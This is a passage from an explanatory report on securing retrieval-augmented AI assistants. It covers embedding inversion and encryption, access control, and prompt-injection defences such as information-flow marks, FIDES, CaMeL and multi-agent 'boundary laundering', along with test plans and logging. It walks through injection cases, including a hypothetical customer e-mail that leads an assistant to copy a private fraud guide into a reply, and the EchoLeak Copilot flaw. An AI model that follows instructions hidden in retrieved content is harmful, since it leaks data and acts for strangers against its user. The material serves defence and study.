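Encryption can reduce the risk even when an outside company runs the search. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to alter embeddings with a secret key while roughly preserving which passages are closest to a question. The server can then find the best matches without seeing the original embeddings. This reduced the reconstruction score from 83.0 to 12.4. Encrypting a batch of 128 embeddings took about 15 milliseconds, in addition to the 80 needed to create them.

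Many words were still recovered despite the score of 12.4. A separate measure of matching words fell only from 0.95 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those words were probably common ones, but the test didn't count names or other sensitive details separately.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a low score is meaningful only if the attack works well on unprotected data. They cite *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test on hospital notes using ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The standard reconstruction software scored 0.009 with no defence, so any defence would have seemed highly effective. After the researchers adapted the software to medical text and improved its search, it scored 0.232 on the records they retained for that test.

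*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that adding a little random noise to embeddings was an effective defence against a standard attack. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, then tested reconstruction software designed for noisy embeddings, which achieved a BLEU score about 2.5 times that of the standard software. Ye and colleagues tested their encryption only against standard reconstruction software, so a specialised attack might recover more than their results suggest.

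### Deleted vectors that remain on disk

When somebody deletes a passage, a vector database may only mark its embedding as deleted. Searches no longer return the passage, but the embedding stays on disk because removing it would disrupt the links the index uses to find other passages.

Chakraborttii and colleagues found such leftovers in ChromaDB and FAISS, two widely used search systems. A third, Weaviate, used more disk space after a deletion than before, which suggests that it also kept the data. Their reconstructions of 500 deleted Wikipedia passages from ChromaDB had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.207. They also recovered the correct surname from 49.9% of 1,000 invented patient records. An attacker would need access to the stored files or a backup, so the clerk couldn't recover the data by questioning the assistant.

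Encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key reduced the score from 0.207 to 0. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. But the scrambled entries remained in the index and lowered the share of correct search results in the top ten from 100% to 90.4%, so the firm would still need to rebuild the index from time to time.

The protection fails if a deleted key can be recovered. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave a key recoverable from disk. They recommend storing keys in separate, secure hardware or securely overwriting them.

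The firm should encrypt vectors from the start and keep the keys out of its backups, so that destroying a key also makes the backup copies unreadable. If it encrypts a vector only when somebody deletes it, last month's backup can still contain an unencrypted copy.

### Access control inside the embedding space

Some researchers have tried to build permissions into the embeddings. A trusted server has a secret transformation for each access group, such as HR, and applies it to the group's passages and to authorised users' questions. The questions then match their own group's passages much better than those of other groups, and the database needs no separate permission filter.

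In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods and a combination of two of them on 3,600 medical documents divided into nine access groups. Without access control, every search returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of results were forbidden. With each method, searches returned no forbidden documents and found relevant ones as often as pre-filtering did.

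The methods protected the data much less well in other ways:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can somebody recover the original embeddings? | Yes, with 200 to 400 matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings |
| Can an outsider to a group create a working query for it? | Yes, with 200 to 1,800 pairs |
| Can the database's operator tell which passages belong to the same group? | Almost perfectly, without any pairs or keys |

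The researchers counted the first two attacks as successful when searches reproduced at least 80% of the correct top ten results. Both attacks make the strong assumption that the user colludes with the database's operator to obtain pairs from the target group. The grouping result doesn't depend on collusion, so an operator who couldn't read the firm's HR passages could still identify them as a group and count them.

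One of the methods, the type of encryption that Ye and colleagues started from, had all three weaknesses. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that a trusted server authenticate every query and that organisations change the secret transformations regularly, but leave testing these measures to future work.

A wrong setting can also ruin the search while the access control appears to work. When the researchers used one method's published setting with a different similarity measure, searches returned only 2% of the results they should have, but still nothing forbidden. Since an ordinary pre-filter gives equally good results, the firm has little reason to replace it with one of these methods.

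### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without ever receiving the decryption key. Partially homomorphic encryption supports only certain operations, such as addition, but this can be enough to compare embeddings.

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. A special processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so the computer's operator and other programs can't read it. The processor can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. A customer can check this statement before sending the software a decryption key.

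| | Homomorphic encryption | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Can the program doing the calculation read the data? | No | Yes |
| What the customer must trust | The encryption scheme and the storage of its own keys | The processor and the program running on it |
| Main cost | Much slower calculations | Suitable hardware, with a usually much smaller slowdown |
| Realistic use for an assistant | Parts of the search | The search and the language model |

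Sources disagree about how much computation homomorphic search requires. *RemoteRAG* (2024) presents a system that uses partially homomorphic encryption to hide a user's question from a cloud service, and reports that it finds the right documents with little extra computation. Ye and colleagues consider the extra computation significant. They encrypted 2,339 embeddings a second with their own method, compared with 250 to 300 reported for *RemoteRAG*.

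That comparison matters little for the invented firm, because even at 250 a second, encrypting one question takes 4 milliseconds. The figure also leaves out the time it takes to compare the encrypted question with the stored passages. *RemoteRAG* keeps the documents unencrypted on the server, so it would hide the clerk's question from the provider but not the firm's data.

Hiding a question can also mean retrieving more text. Ye and colleagues add noise to the question so that the server can't easily recognise repeated searches. With 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, their system had to retrieve between 58 and 258 candidates, depending on the amount of noise, to be sure of including the best five.

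The path a search takes through an index can reveal information even when the embeddings are encrypted. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a server could recover 18.3% of the links between entries. A defence that concealed the path reduced this to 6.8%, but the search also missed more relevant passages.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends on the processor, the model and how much data moves in and out of the protected area, so an organisation should measure it on its own workload. Researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of these processors, so the hardware's protection is imperfect.

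The choice also depends on who runs the language model. In Ye and colleagues' system, the user's computer decrypts the retrieved passages and adds them to the prompt. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the plain text, even though the company storing the index never did. Confidential computing can also protect the prompt from the model's operator if the model runs inside the protected area. But an attestation only identifies the software, so if the software's permission filter is faulty, the assistant can still show the clerk a salary review.

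## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in retrieved content

Even if the firm's permission filter has no faults, the assistant can still act on a stranger's instructions. Suppose a dishonest customer complains by e-mail about a late delivery, and the clerk asks the assistant to reply. The e-mail also contains text meant for the assistant. The assistant follows it and copies the support team's guide to spotting false claims into the reply. Before the reply goes out, the firm's software makes four checks:

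| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| May the clerk read the guide? | Yes |
| May the assistant read it for her? | Yes |
| May both of them write to customers? | Yes |
| Does this customer have an open case? | Yes |

All four answers are correct, but the clerk never asked the assistant to send the guide. The rules cover who makes a request and what it affects, but not whose idea it was. The customer has turned the assistant into a confused deputy, because he can't open the guide but can write to a program that can. He might get an undeserved refund the same way, if it stayed within the limits for his order. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anybody has authorised.

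For the same reason, a perfect score for a permission filter can be misleading. In Arceo and Narsing's experiment, none of the 90 probes containing instructions retrieved a forbidden passage once the filter was on. But the researchers counted a leak only when the search returned another tenant's document. The guide belongs to the clerk's own department, so the filter would allow it, and the test would count no leak wherever the assistant sent it afterwards. The result is good evidence that hidden instructions can't widen the clerk's access, but it doesn't show what the assistant does with data she may already read.

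### Confirmed flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, an attacker could have extracted sensitive information from the Microsoft 365 services connected to a user's account. "Zero-click" means that the user didn't have to open or approve anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and SharePoint content among the data at risk.

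GCVE's public record for EchoLeak, *CVE-2025-32711*, classifies the cause as injection, in which software fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The researchers who disclosed the vulnerability called it an "LLM scope violation" because the model could reveal privileged internal data without the user intending it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the disclosure, and customers didn't need to install anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, and Field Effect also reported no evidence of real-world use.

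Microsoft has since confirmed similar flaws. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command injection in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The description doesn't specify whether the commands were hidden in content that Copilot retrieved. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and published the notice for transparency. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another flaw from this year that required no action from customers.

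*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products besides Copilot in which researchers had demonstrated data theft since 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Suppliers fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The models could still follow an attacker's instructions, but had no way to send out the data they had collected.

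### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send data out.

Stealing data through hidden instructions requires untrusted content that carries the instructions, private data that the attacker wants, and an outgoing channel that sends the data to the attacker. Without any one of them, this kind of theft fails.

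The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An agent with no e-mail tool can still send data out if it can request a web page, load an image or give the user a link to click. A firm can also meet all three conditions by accident when it connects tools from different suppliers, even if each tool seems safe alone. Willison points out that a single tool can meet all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

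Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea by recommending that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy input (A), having access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and being able to change things or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate its actions.

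Meta's third property is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that change something. An assistant that could issue refunds but not send data out would fall outside Willison's warning, which concerns data theft, but it would still count as dangerous under Meta's rule. Meta's version is therefore the better guide for the firm, whose assistant has all three properties. The table shows what the firm would lose by removing each one.

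| Property removed | How the firm could do it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Let the assistant read only documents written by staff | It can't read complaints |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Give it only public documents, such as the returns policy | It can't look up orders or reach the payment system |
| Changes and external communication | Let it draft replies and propose refunds for the clerk to send | Nothing happens without her |

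The firm loses least by removing the third property, since the assistant still does the reading and writing. The nightly refund job already works this way. During the day, though, the clerk would have to approve every reply and every small refund, and she might stop reading them closely.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the internet first, then permanently disable its external communication before it accesses internal systems. Web content it had read might still mislead it, but it could no longer send anything out.

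Meta says the rule supplements least privilege. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or give a user false information, and a user can still approve a harmful action without checking it. Meta also concedes that the rule doesn't suit some useful agents, such as background processes that can't wait for a person.

### Marking data with its origin

The Rule of Two treats the assistant as a whole, so it restricts harmless replies as much as harmful ones. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) explains how to use provenance labels to apply it to agents. These labels record how far the system trusts a piece of data and who may receive it.

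Software adds the marks when data enters the system, usually in the code that connects each tool. Anyone can write to the firm, so the text of a customer's e-mail is untrusted. The sender's address can have a different mark from the text if the mail server has authenticated it. The firm might mark the data in the customer's case like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Yes | Anyone |
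| The customer's e-mail | No | The customer and support staff |
| The record of his order | Yes | The customer and support staff |
| The returns policy | Yes | Anyone |
| The guide to spotting false claims | Yes | Support staff |

The first row lists the clerk's request as public because the assistant's reply depends on it. If only support staff could receive the request, the software would have to block every reply to a customer. Costa and colleagues also treat the user's request as trusted and public unless there is a reason not to.

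The marks then spread to everything the assistant derives from the data. A text based on several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may receive all of the sources may receive it. For a text x based on n sources,

readers(x) = readers(1) ∩ readers(2) ∩ … ∩ readers(n).

A language model's answer must take on the marks of the whole prompt, including passages the model may have ignored, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. The early system ADEPT had a similar rule.

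Before a tool runs, the enforcement point compares the marks with the action. The firm needs two rules:

1. The assistant may send a text only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.
2. The decision to use a tool, and any details that could cause harm, must come from trusted data.

For e-mail, the second rule covers the recipient's address but not the body, so the assistant can quote the customer's complaint back to him. For a refund, it covers the order number, the amount and the reason. The rules lead to these decisions:

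| Proposed action | Marks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer using his e-mail, his order and the returns policy | He may receive all three | Send |
| Add text from the guide to the reply | Only support staff may receive the result | Refuse |
| Send the reply to an address found in the e-mail | Untrusted recipient | Refuse |
| Refund an amount stated in the e-mail | Untrusted amount | Refuse, or ask the clerk |
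| Refund the delivery charge recorded with the order, because the carrier's records show a delay | Trusted details | Apply the ordinary refund rules |

The second row prevents the disclosure that passed all four of the firm's earlier checks. The software doesn't have to detect the instruction in the e-mail. It would also block the reply if the assistant had included the guide by mistake.

In terms of attribute-based access control, the marks are further attributes for the permit function to consider. In Cedar, the firm could write the first rule as follows:

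```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"Assistant",
  action == Action::"SendMail",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has dataReaders &&
  context has recipients &&
  context.dataReaders.containsAll(context.recipients)
};
```

If the marks are missing, the rule forbids the message. Ordinary code, not the model, must supply the marks, as with other attributes that can widen access.

### Letting the assistant use an e-mail it can't trust

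The second rule makes refunds difficult. The assistant has to read the complaint to find out what went wrong, but once the e-mail is in its prompt, all its later decisions are untrusted. As with SEAgent's rule on untrusted input, a simple agent could then never issue a refund after reading a customer's e-mail.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that avoids much of this problem. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name, such as "e-mail 1", and gives the main model only the name. The main model can tell a tool to use "e-mail 1" without reading its contents. This part of the design builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

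The main model can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of its answer. For example, the firm could allow only four answers about a complaint: late, damaged, wrong item or other. An attacker who fully controlled the quarantined model could choose only one of those answers, which conveys two bits of information. That is too little to carry an instruction, so the firm could let the answer influence what happens next.

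The refund would then take five steps:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to handle the case.
2. The software takes the order number from the ticket system.
3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and answers "late".
4. The assistant checks the carrier's records and finds that the parcel arrived six days late.
5. The enforcement point applies the ordinary refund rules to the amount in the order record.

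A customer can still falsely claim that a product was damaged, and the firm has no delivery record to check this against. But he could tell a human clerk the same lie, and it would affect only his own order.

### What FIDES achieved and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose short tasks cover office work, travel, banking and chat. With GPT-4o and no rules on marks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the researchers considered harmless or miscounted. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with the rules on.

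The rules alone therefore stopped the attacks, but FIDES completes more ordinary tasks under those rules. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat and web | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

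Travel is the exception for two reasons. The rules allowed many of its tools to run on untrusted data, so the basic agent completed no fewer tasks under them, and GPT-4o struggled to handle the stored names. With OpenAI's more capable o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent under the rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably do better.

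Better models can't recover every lost task. In about 43% of the banking and chat tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

The security result also depends on favourable marking, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A firm has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must mark every field that a stranger could influence, including ones nobody has attacked yet. If it forgets to mark the free-text note that customers can add to an order, the assistant will treat that note as trusted.

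FIDES also takes longer than a basic agent because each question to the quarantined model adds a step. Costa and colleagues did not optimise its speed.

### CaMeL: writing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan before the system reads any untrusted data. A quarantined model without tools processes that data. A custom interpreter carries out the plan, tracking where each value came from and applying the security rules before each tool call.

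The plan is a short Python program that can contain alternatives, such as "if the parcel was late, refund the delivery charge". An e-mail can influence which alternative runs but can't add one. If the clerk's request gives the planner no reason to send the guide to anybody, the e-mail can't add that step.

Fixing the plan first provides much of the protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. The attacks in the other 47 could use steps already in the plan, so stopping them depends on the marks.

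A firm with a few routine tasks could get the first kind of protection without CaMeL. A developer could write the five refund steps as ordinary code and use models only to classify the complaint and draft the reply. This is less flexible, but the firm can test the sequence in advance.

Reports of CaMeL's task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but the source they cite for that figure is an unrelated paper. Later tests found much lower rates. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each compared CaMeL with their own defence, and Garby and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks.

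| Test | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30.0% | 63.5% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with *SecureClaw* |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 runs | About twice as many with CaMeL's rules off |

Developers of competing systems have little reason to tune CaMeL well, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model that may write poor plans. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's published software to its test. Still, in all three tests, CaMeL stopped the attacks but also prevented a lot of legitimate work.

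More capable models reduce part of this loss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of five models on tasks that several agents carry out together. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests separated planning from reading but used no rules on marks. Since turning on those rules halved CaMeL's completion rate in the banking test, a firm that wants both kinds of protection can expect to lose more than 13 points.

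CaMeL also needs preparation. The planner writes its program before seeing any results, so a developer must document the exact format of every tool's output. Each tool also needs its own rules, which Tallam and Miller, whose company sells AI security, expect to become inconsistent in organisations with hundreds of tools. They estimate that processing ten e-mails could take more than ten seconds, based on published response times of one to two seconds per GPT-4 call rather than a test of CaMeL. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model.

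### Where marks fail

Marks protect data only if every component passes them on. Suppose the assistant summarises the customer's e-mail and asks a separate mail agent to send the summary to a colleague. If the summary is part of the request, the mail agent treats it as an instruction from its user. Text that the assistant handled as untrusted is now treated as trusted, even though both agents run CaMeL correctly.

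Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents that handled job applications. Text planted in a database led the last agent to send applicants' details to an outsider. They also proved that every system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has some task in which text from that source becomes part of another agent's instructions. For the proof, they assumed that an agent can use any of its tools in some task and pass the result to any other tool or agent it can call.

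Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other holds the data, with its marks, and the receiving agent's planner can't read it. They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by another 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

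The boundary matters more than the small difference between 0.2% and zero might suggest. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents crossed it, so an attacker who knew about that weakness would concentrate on it. The attacks in the test were also fairly weak against current models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection, though the researchers warn against interpreting this as general immunity.

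Marks can also miss information that a program reveals by doing nothing. Suppose a plan changes a public status only if a customer's account is under fraud investigation. If the status stays the same, anyone who knows the plan can infer that there is no investigation. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't mark the unchanged status as private, because the step that would have changed it never ran. FIDES's guarantee excludes such indirect leaks, which computer scientists described in the 1970s, by design, because blocking them would prevent too much ordinary work.

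Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a mark, and they verified its security guarantees with a proof checker. An agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's rules turned off, partly because its plans can explicitly declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable, a step called endorsement. A reviewer can find each endorsement in the plan, but an overly broad one removes the protection.

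Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. An agent can't do this task while ignoring the file's instructions. Garby and colleagues found similar cases in the evaluations of CaMeL and other systems, and regard them as a limit of the whole approach. The equivalent at the firm would be a clerk who tells the assistant to do whatever a customer's e-mail asks. The firm can still enforce its refund limits in that case and require the clerk to approve the specific payment.

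The marks control tool calls but don't ensure that an answer is true. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, and the clerk might act on that summary herself. She should therefore be able to open the original e-mail next to it.

### Filters that look for hidden instructions

Many suppliers sell filters that scan incoming text for instructions meant for a model. They are easier to add than marks because the firm doesn't have to label its data or change how the assistant plans. *AgentSys* compared one such filter, from ProtectAI, with CaMeL and with prompt sandwiching, a simple technique that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini.

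| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 14.7% | 63.2% |
| ProtectAI's filter | 6.8% | 40.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |

The filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also made the agent fail at more than a third of its ordinary tasks. A filter can therefore disrupt legitimate work even when it doesn't stop an attack.

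Willison is deeply suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can try repeatedly with almost no effort. If a filter had an independent 95% chance of catching each attack, someone who sent 20 malicious e-mails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Filters generally catch a smaller share of attacks when attackers adapt their text to them than they do in tests on a fixed set of attacks.

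A filter is still useful as an alarm. If it flags a customer's e-mail, the software can leave the message for the clerk to read, and a series of flagged messages may show that somebody is targeting the firm. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also mark a document as trusted after a filter clears it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The firm should therefore let a filter add restrictions but never remove an untrusted mark.

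## Testing, logging and withdrawing access

The firm should write down the tests and pass marks before testing starts, and someone who didn't build the assistant should decide whether it is safe enough to give to staff. Otherwise, a developer who sees one leak in 300 attempts may find a reason why it doesn't count.

### A test plan with 45 cases

The firm can plant fake documents and check who can get their contents, as in the "Project Bunny" test of Copilot. It needs nine, one for each of three departments at each of three sensitivity levels. Each document contains an invented project name and an invented fact, such as "Project Heron will cost 41,370 euros". Because the contents are invented, a leak would harm nobody, and the model can't have learned the fact in training.

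Data can reach an answer by at least five paths, so the plan has 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 cases.

| Path | Preparation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Index the document | Ask about the project |
| Mail | Put the text in a message in a department mailbox | Ask what recent mail mentions about the project |
| Conversation memory | Have a permitted account discuss the project | Ask about it in a new conversation |
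| Cached answers | Have a permitted account ask a question | Ask the same question from another account |
| Tool output | Put the fact in a test record | Ask about the record |

In each case, test accounts from all three departments request the fact. Only the account from the document's own department should get it, so 45 requests are permitted and 90 are forbidden. For the six documents above the lowest level, an account in the right department but with too little clearance also requests the fact, which adds 30 forbidden requests.

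The permitted requests should come first, because they show whether the assistant can find the document at all. An assistant that cannot find it would pass a test that counts only leaks. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested assistants that remember the conversations of 50 simulated people. With ordinary memory software, the assistants failed to find the protected facts, so they had little to disclose. When they were given the relevant conversations directly, they leaked heavily.

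Testers should inspect prompts as well as answers. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) plants unique markers in forbidden material and records whether each marker reaches the model and whether the model repeats it. Suppose a faulty filter lets a forbidden document into 10% of prompts, and the model repeats the secret in 5% of those cases. Only 0.5% of answers leak the secret, so a tester who checks 90 answers has a 64% chance of seeing no leak (0.995⁹⁰). If the tester checks the 90 prompts instead, the chance of missing the fault is less than 1 in 10,000 (0.9⁹⁰).

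Alpay and Alpay also warn that an answer without the marker can still leak information, because the model may paraphrase. Automatic checks can miss many of these leaks. When Liu and colleagues compared an automatic search for exact answers with human judgement, the search flagged only 52% of the responses in which people found content from the source. Somebody should therefore read a sample of the firm's test answers.

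The plan should also test how the system handles faults. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of documents had no permission label. When the system let unlabelled documents through, 12.5% of the forbidden documents reached the models, which copied long passages from most or all of them. When the system refused unlabelled documents, none got through, although the models did slightly worse on ordinary questions. The firm can remove some labels from its planted documents, and briefly switch off the decision point, to check that the assistant refuses in both cases.

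The person who decides on the launch could use this table:

| Test | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| 45 permitted requests | At least 43 return the right fact |
| 120 forbidden requests for planted documents | No planted text appears in any prompt or answer |
| 300 random questions about real forbidden passages | No forbidden passage appears in any prompt |
| Refunds just below, at and above each limit | Every decision matches the written rule |
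| Missing labels and an unavailable decision point | The assistant refuses every affected request |
| A day of follow-up questions by an independent tester | The tester recovers no planted fact |
| A document closed during the test | No path returns it after the promised delay |
| 20 actions chosen from the log | Somebody outside the project can explain who authorised each one |

For the 300 random questions, software can compare the passages in each prompt with the permissions in the original document system. It should not use the labels in the index, because a wrong label would cause the same error in both the filter and the test. The firm should repeat the automated tests whenever it changes the model, the rules, the index or a tool.

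### What zero leaks shows

If each forbidden question has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest leak rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the leak rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

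| Independent questions with no leaks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. For zero cases in 15, Liu and colleagues give an exact bound of 18.1%.

Zero leaks in 300 tests only bounds the leak rate at about 1%. If employees ask 50 questions a day that touch on forbidden material, a 1% leak rate would still cause a leak every two days on average. The firm would need 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

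The questions must also be independent. Asking one question in 300 different wordings mostly tests the same document and the same path. The 120 forbidden requests for planted documents aren't a random sample either, since they involve only nine documents. They are meant to find a path that somebody forgot to protect. If the mail connection has no filter, for example, all 18 tests that request another department's mail could fail at once.

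If a test finds a leak, the firm should fix the cause, repeat the old questions and draw 300 new ones. A software fault may expose the same passage every time somebody asks for it, so the firm should not dismiss the leak as a 0.3% failure rate.

The bound applies only to the kind of question the firm tested, so it doesn't cover a new path, a different group of users or an attacker who learns from each answer.

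### Evidence from 118 studies

Published results often have the same weakness. Of the 118 studies in the October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed effects and one reported weaker protection.

Only 11 studies let an attacker ask repeated questions and adapt them to the answers, while 51 allowed a single question. In 16 studies, the attacker was an authorised user, as the clerk would be. Liu and colleagues were highly concerned about how 72 studies treated uncertainty, because they gave single estimates without confidence intervals or similar checks. They were also concerned about the independence of 109 studies, because researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves.

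The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how many of these defences would protect the firm. Researchers are probably also less likely to publish a defence that failed. A supplier's test results can help the firm choose a product, but they can't replace tests with the firm's own permissions and connections.

The survey's own experiment on copying and hidden facts shows how much the number of questions matters. The researchers used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, each with three hidden facts to recover. The guard removed any run of eight words in an answer that matched a protected document. Without the guard, an attacker with three questions obtained long copied passages from 72.5% of the 40 documents in the main comparison and recovered 60.0% of the hidden facts. The table shows the results with the guard.

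| Questions allowed | Documents with long copied passages | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.3% |

The guard worked as designed, but the model could still paraphrase the facts. A test with one question per document would have missed most of the problem. The 48.3% figure is imprecise because the test used only 40 documents (95% interval 36.7% to 60.8%). A smaller model revealed 31.7%.

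Adding a permission filter to the guard reduced recovery to 22.5%. Some recovery remained partly because the test included documents that users could ask about but not quote. The firm should therefore keep forbidden text out of the prompt rather than rely on a filter to remove it from the answer. It also needs the independent tester in its plan, because a tester can read each answer before choosing the next question.

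### What a log entry needs

Tests before launch can't cover everything the assistant will do, so the firm needs a record of what it did. For a refund of 90 euros, a useful log entry would contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | The clerk |
| Agent | The support assistant, version 12 |
| Delegation | The clerk's permission for one refund on order 4821 |
| Rule | The refund rule, version 7 |
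| Attributes | Case open, assistant's limit 100 euros, session total 90 euros |
| Data touched | The order, the customer's e-mail and the returns policy, version 3 |
| Result | Permitted, and payment completed |

The log entry also needs a time and an identifier that links it to other steps in the same task. The Coalition for Secure AI calls the identifier a correlation ID. Without it, an investigator may find a search, an e-mail and a refund but not be able to tell that they were part of the same task.

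The version numbers and attribute values matter because they change. If the firm raises the refund limit in March, somebody investigating a February refund needs the old limit. The Coalition advises that an organisation should be able to tell from its logs which agents were active at a given time, what permissions they had, and which policies justified each action. It also recommends logging refusals, changes to credentials, and the creation and retirement of agents. A series of refusals may be the first sign that somebody is probing the assistant. The assistant should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

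Logs also create a privacy problem. If 600 employees each ask 20 questions a day and the log copies five passages for each question, it stores 60,000 passages a day, six times the number in the index. Engineers who maintain the log could read salary reviews that the assistant would refuse to show them. The questions are sensitive too, since an employee may ask about sick leave before telling a manager about an illness.

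The firm can reduce this risk by logging passage identifiers and versions instead of text. An investigator with the right permissions can look up the passages later if the firm has kept the old versions. If the firm needs to log full questions and answers, it could delete them after 30 days and keep the shorter entries longer. It should restrict access to the log and record who reads it.

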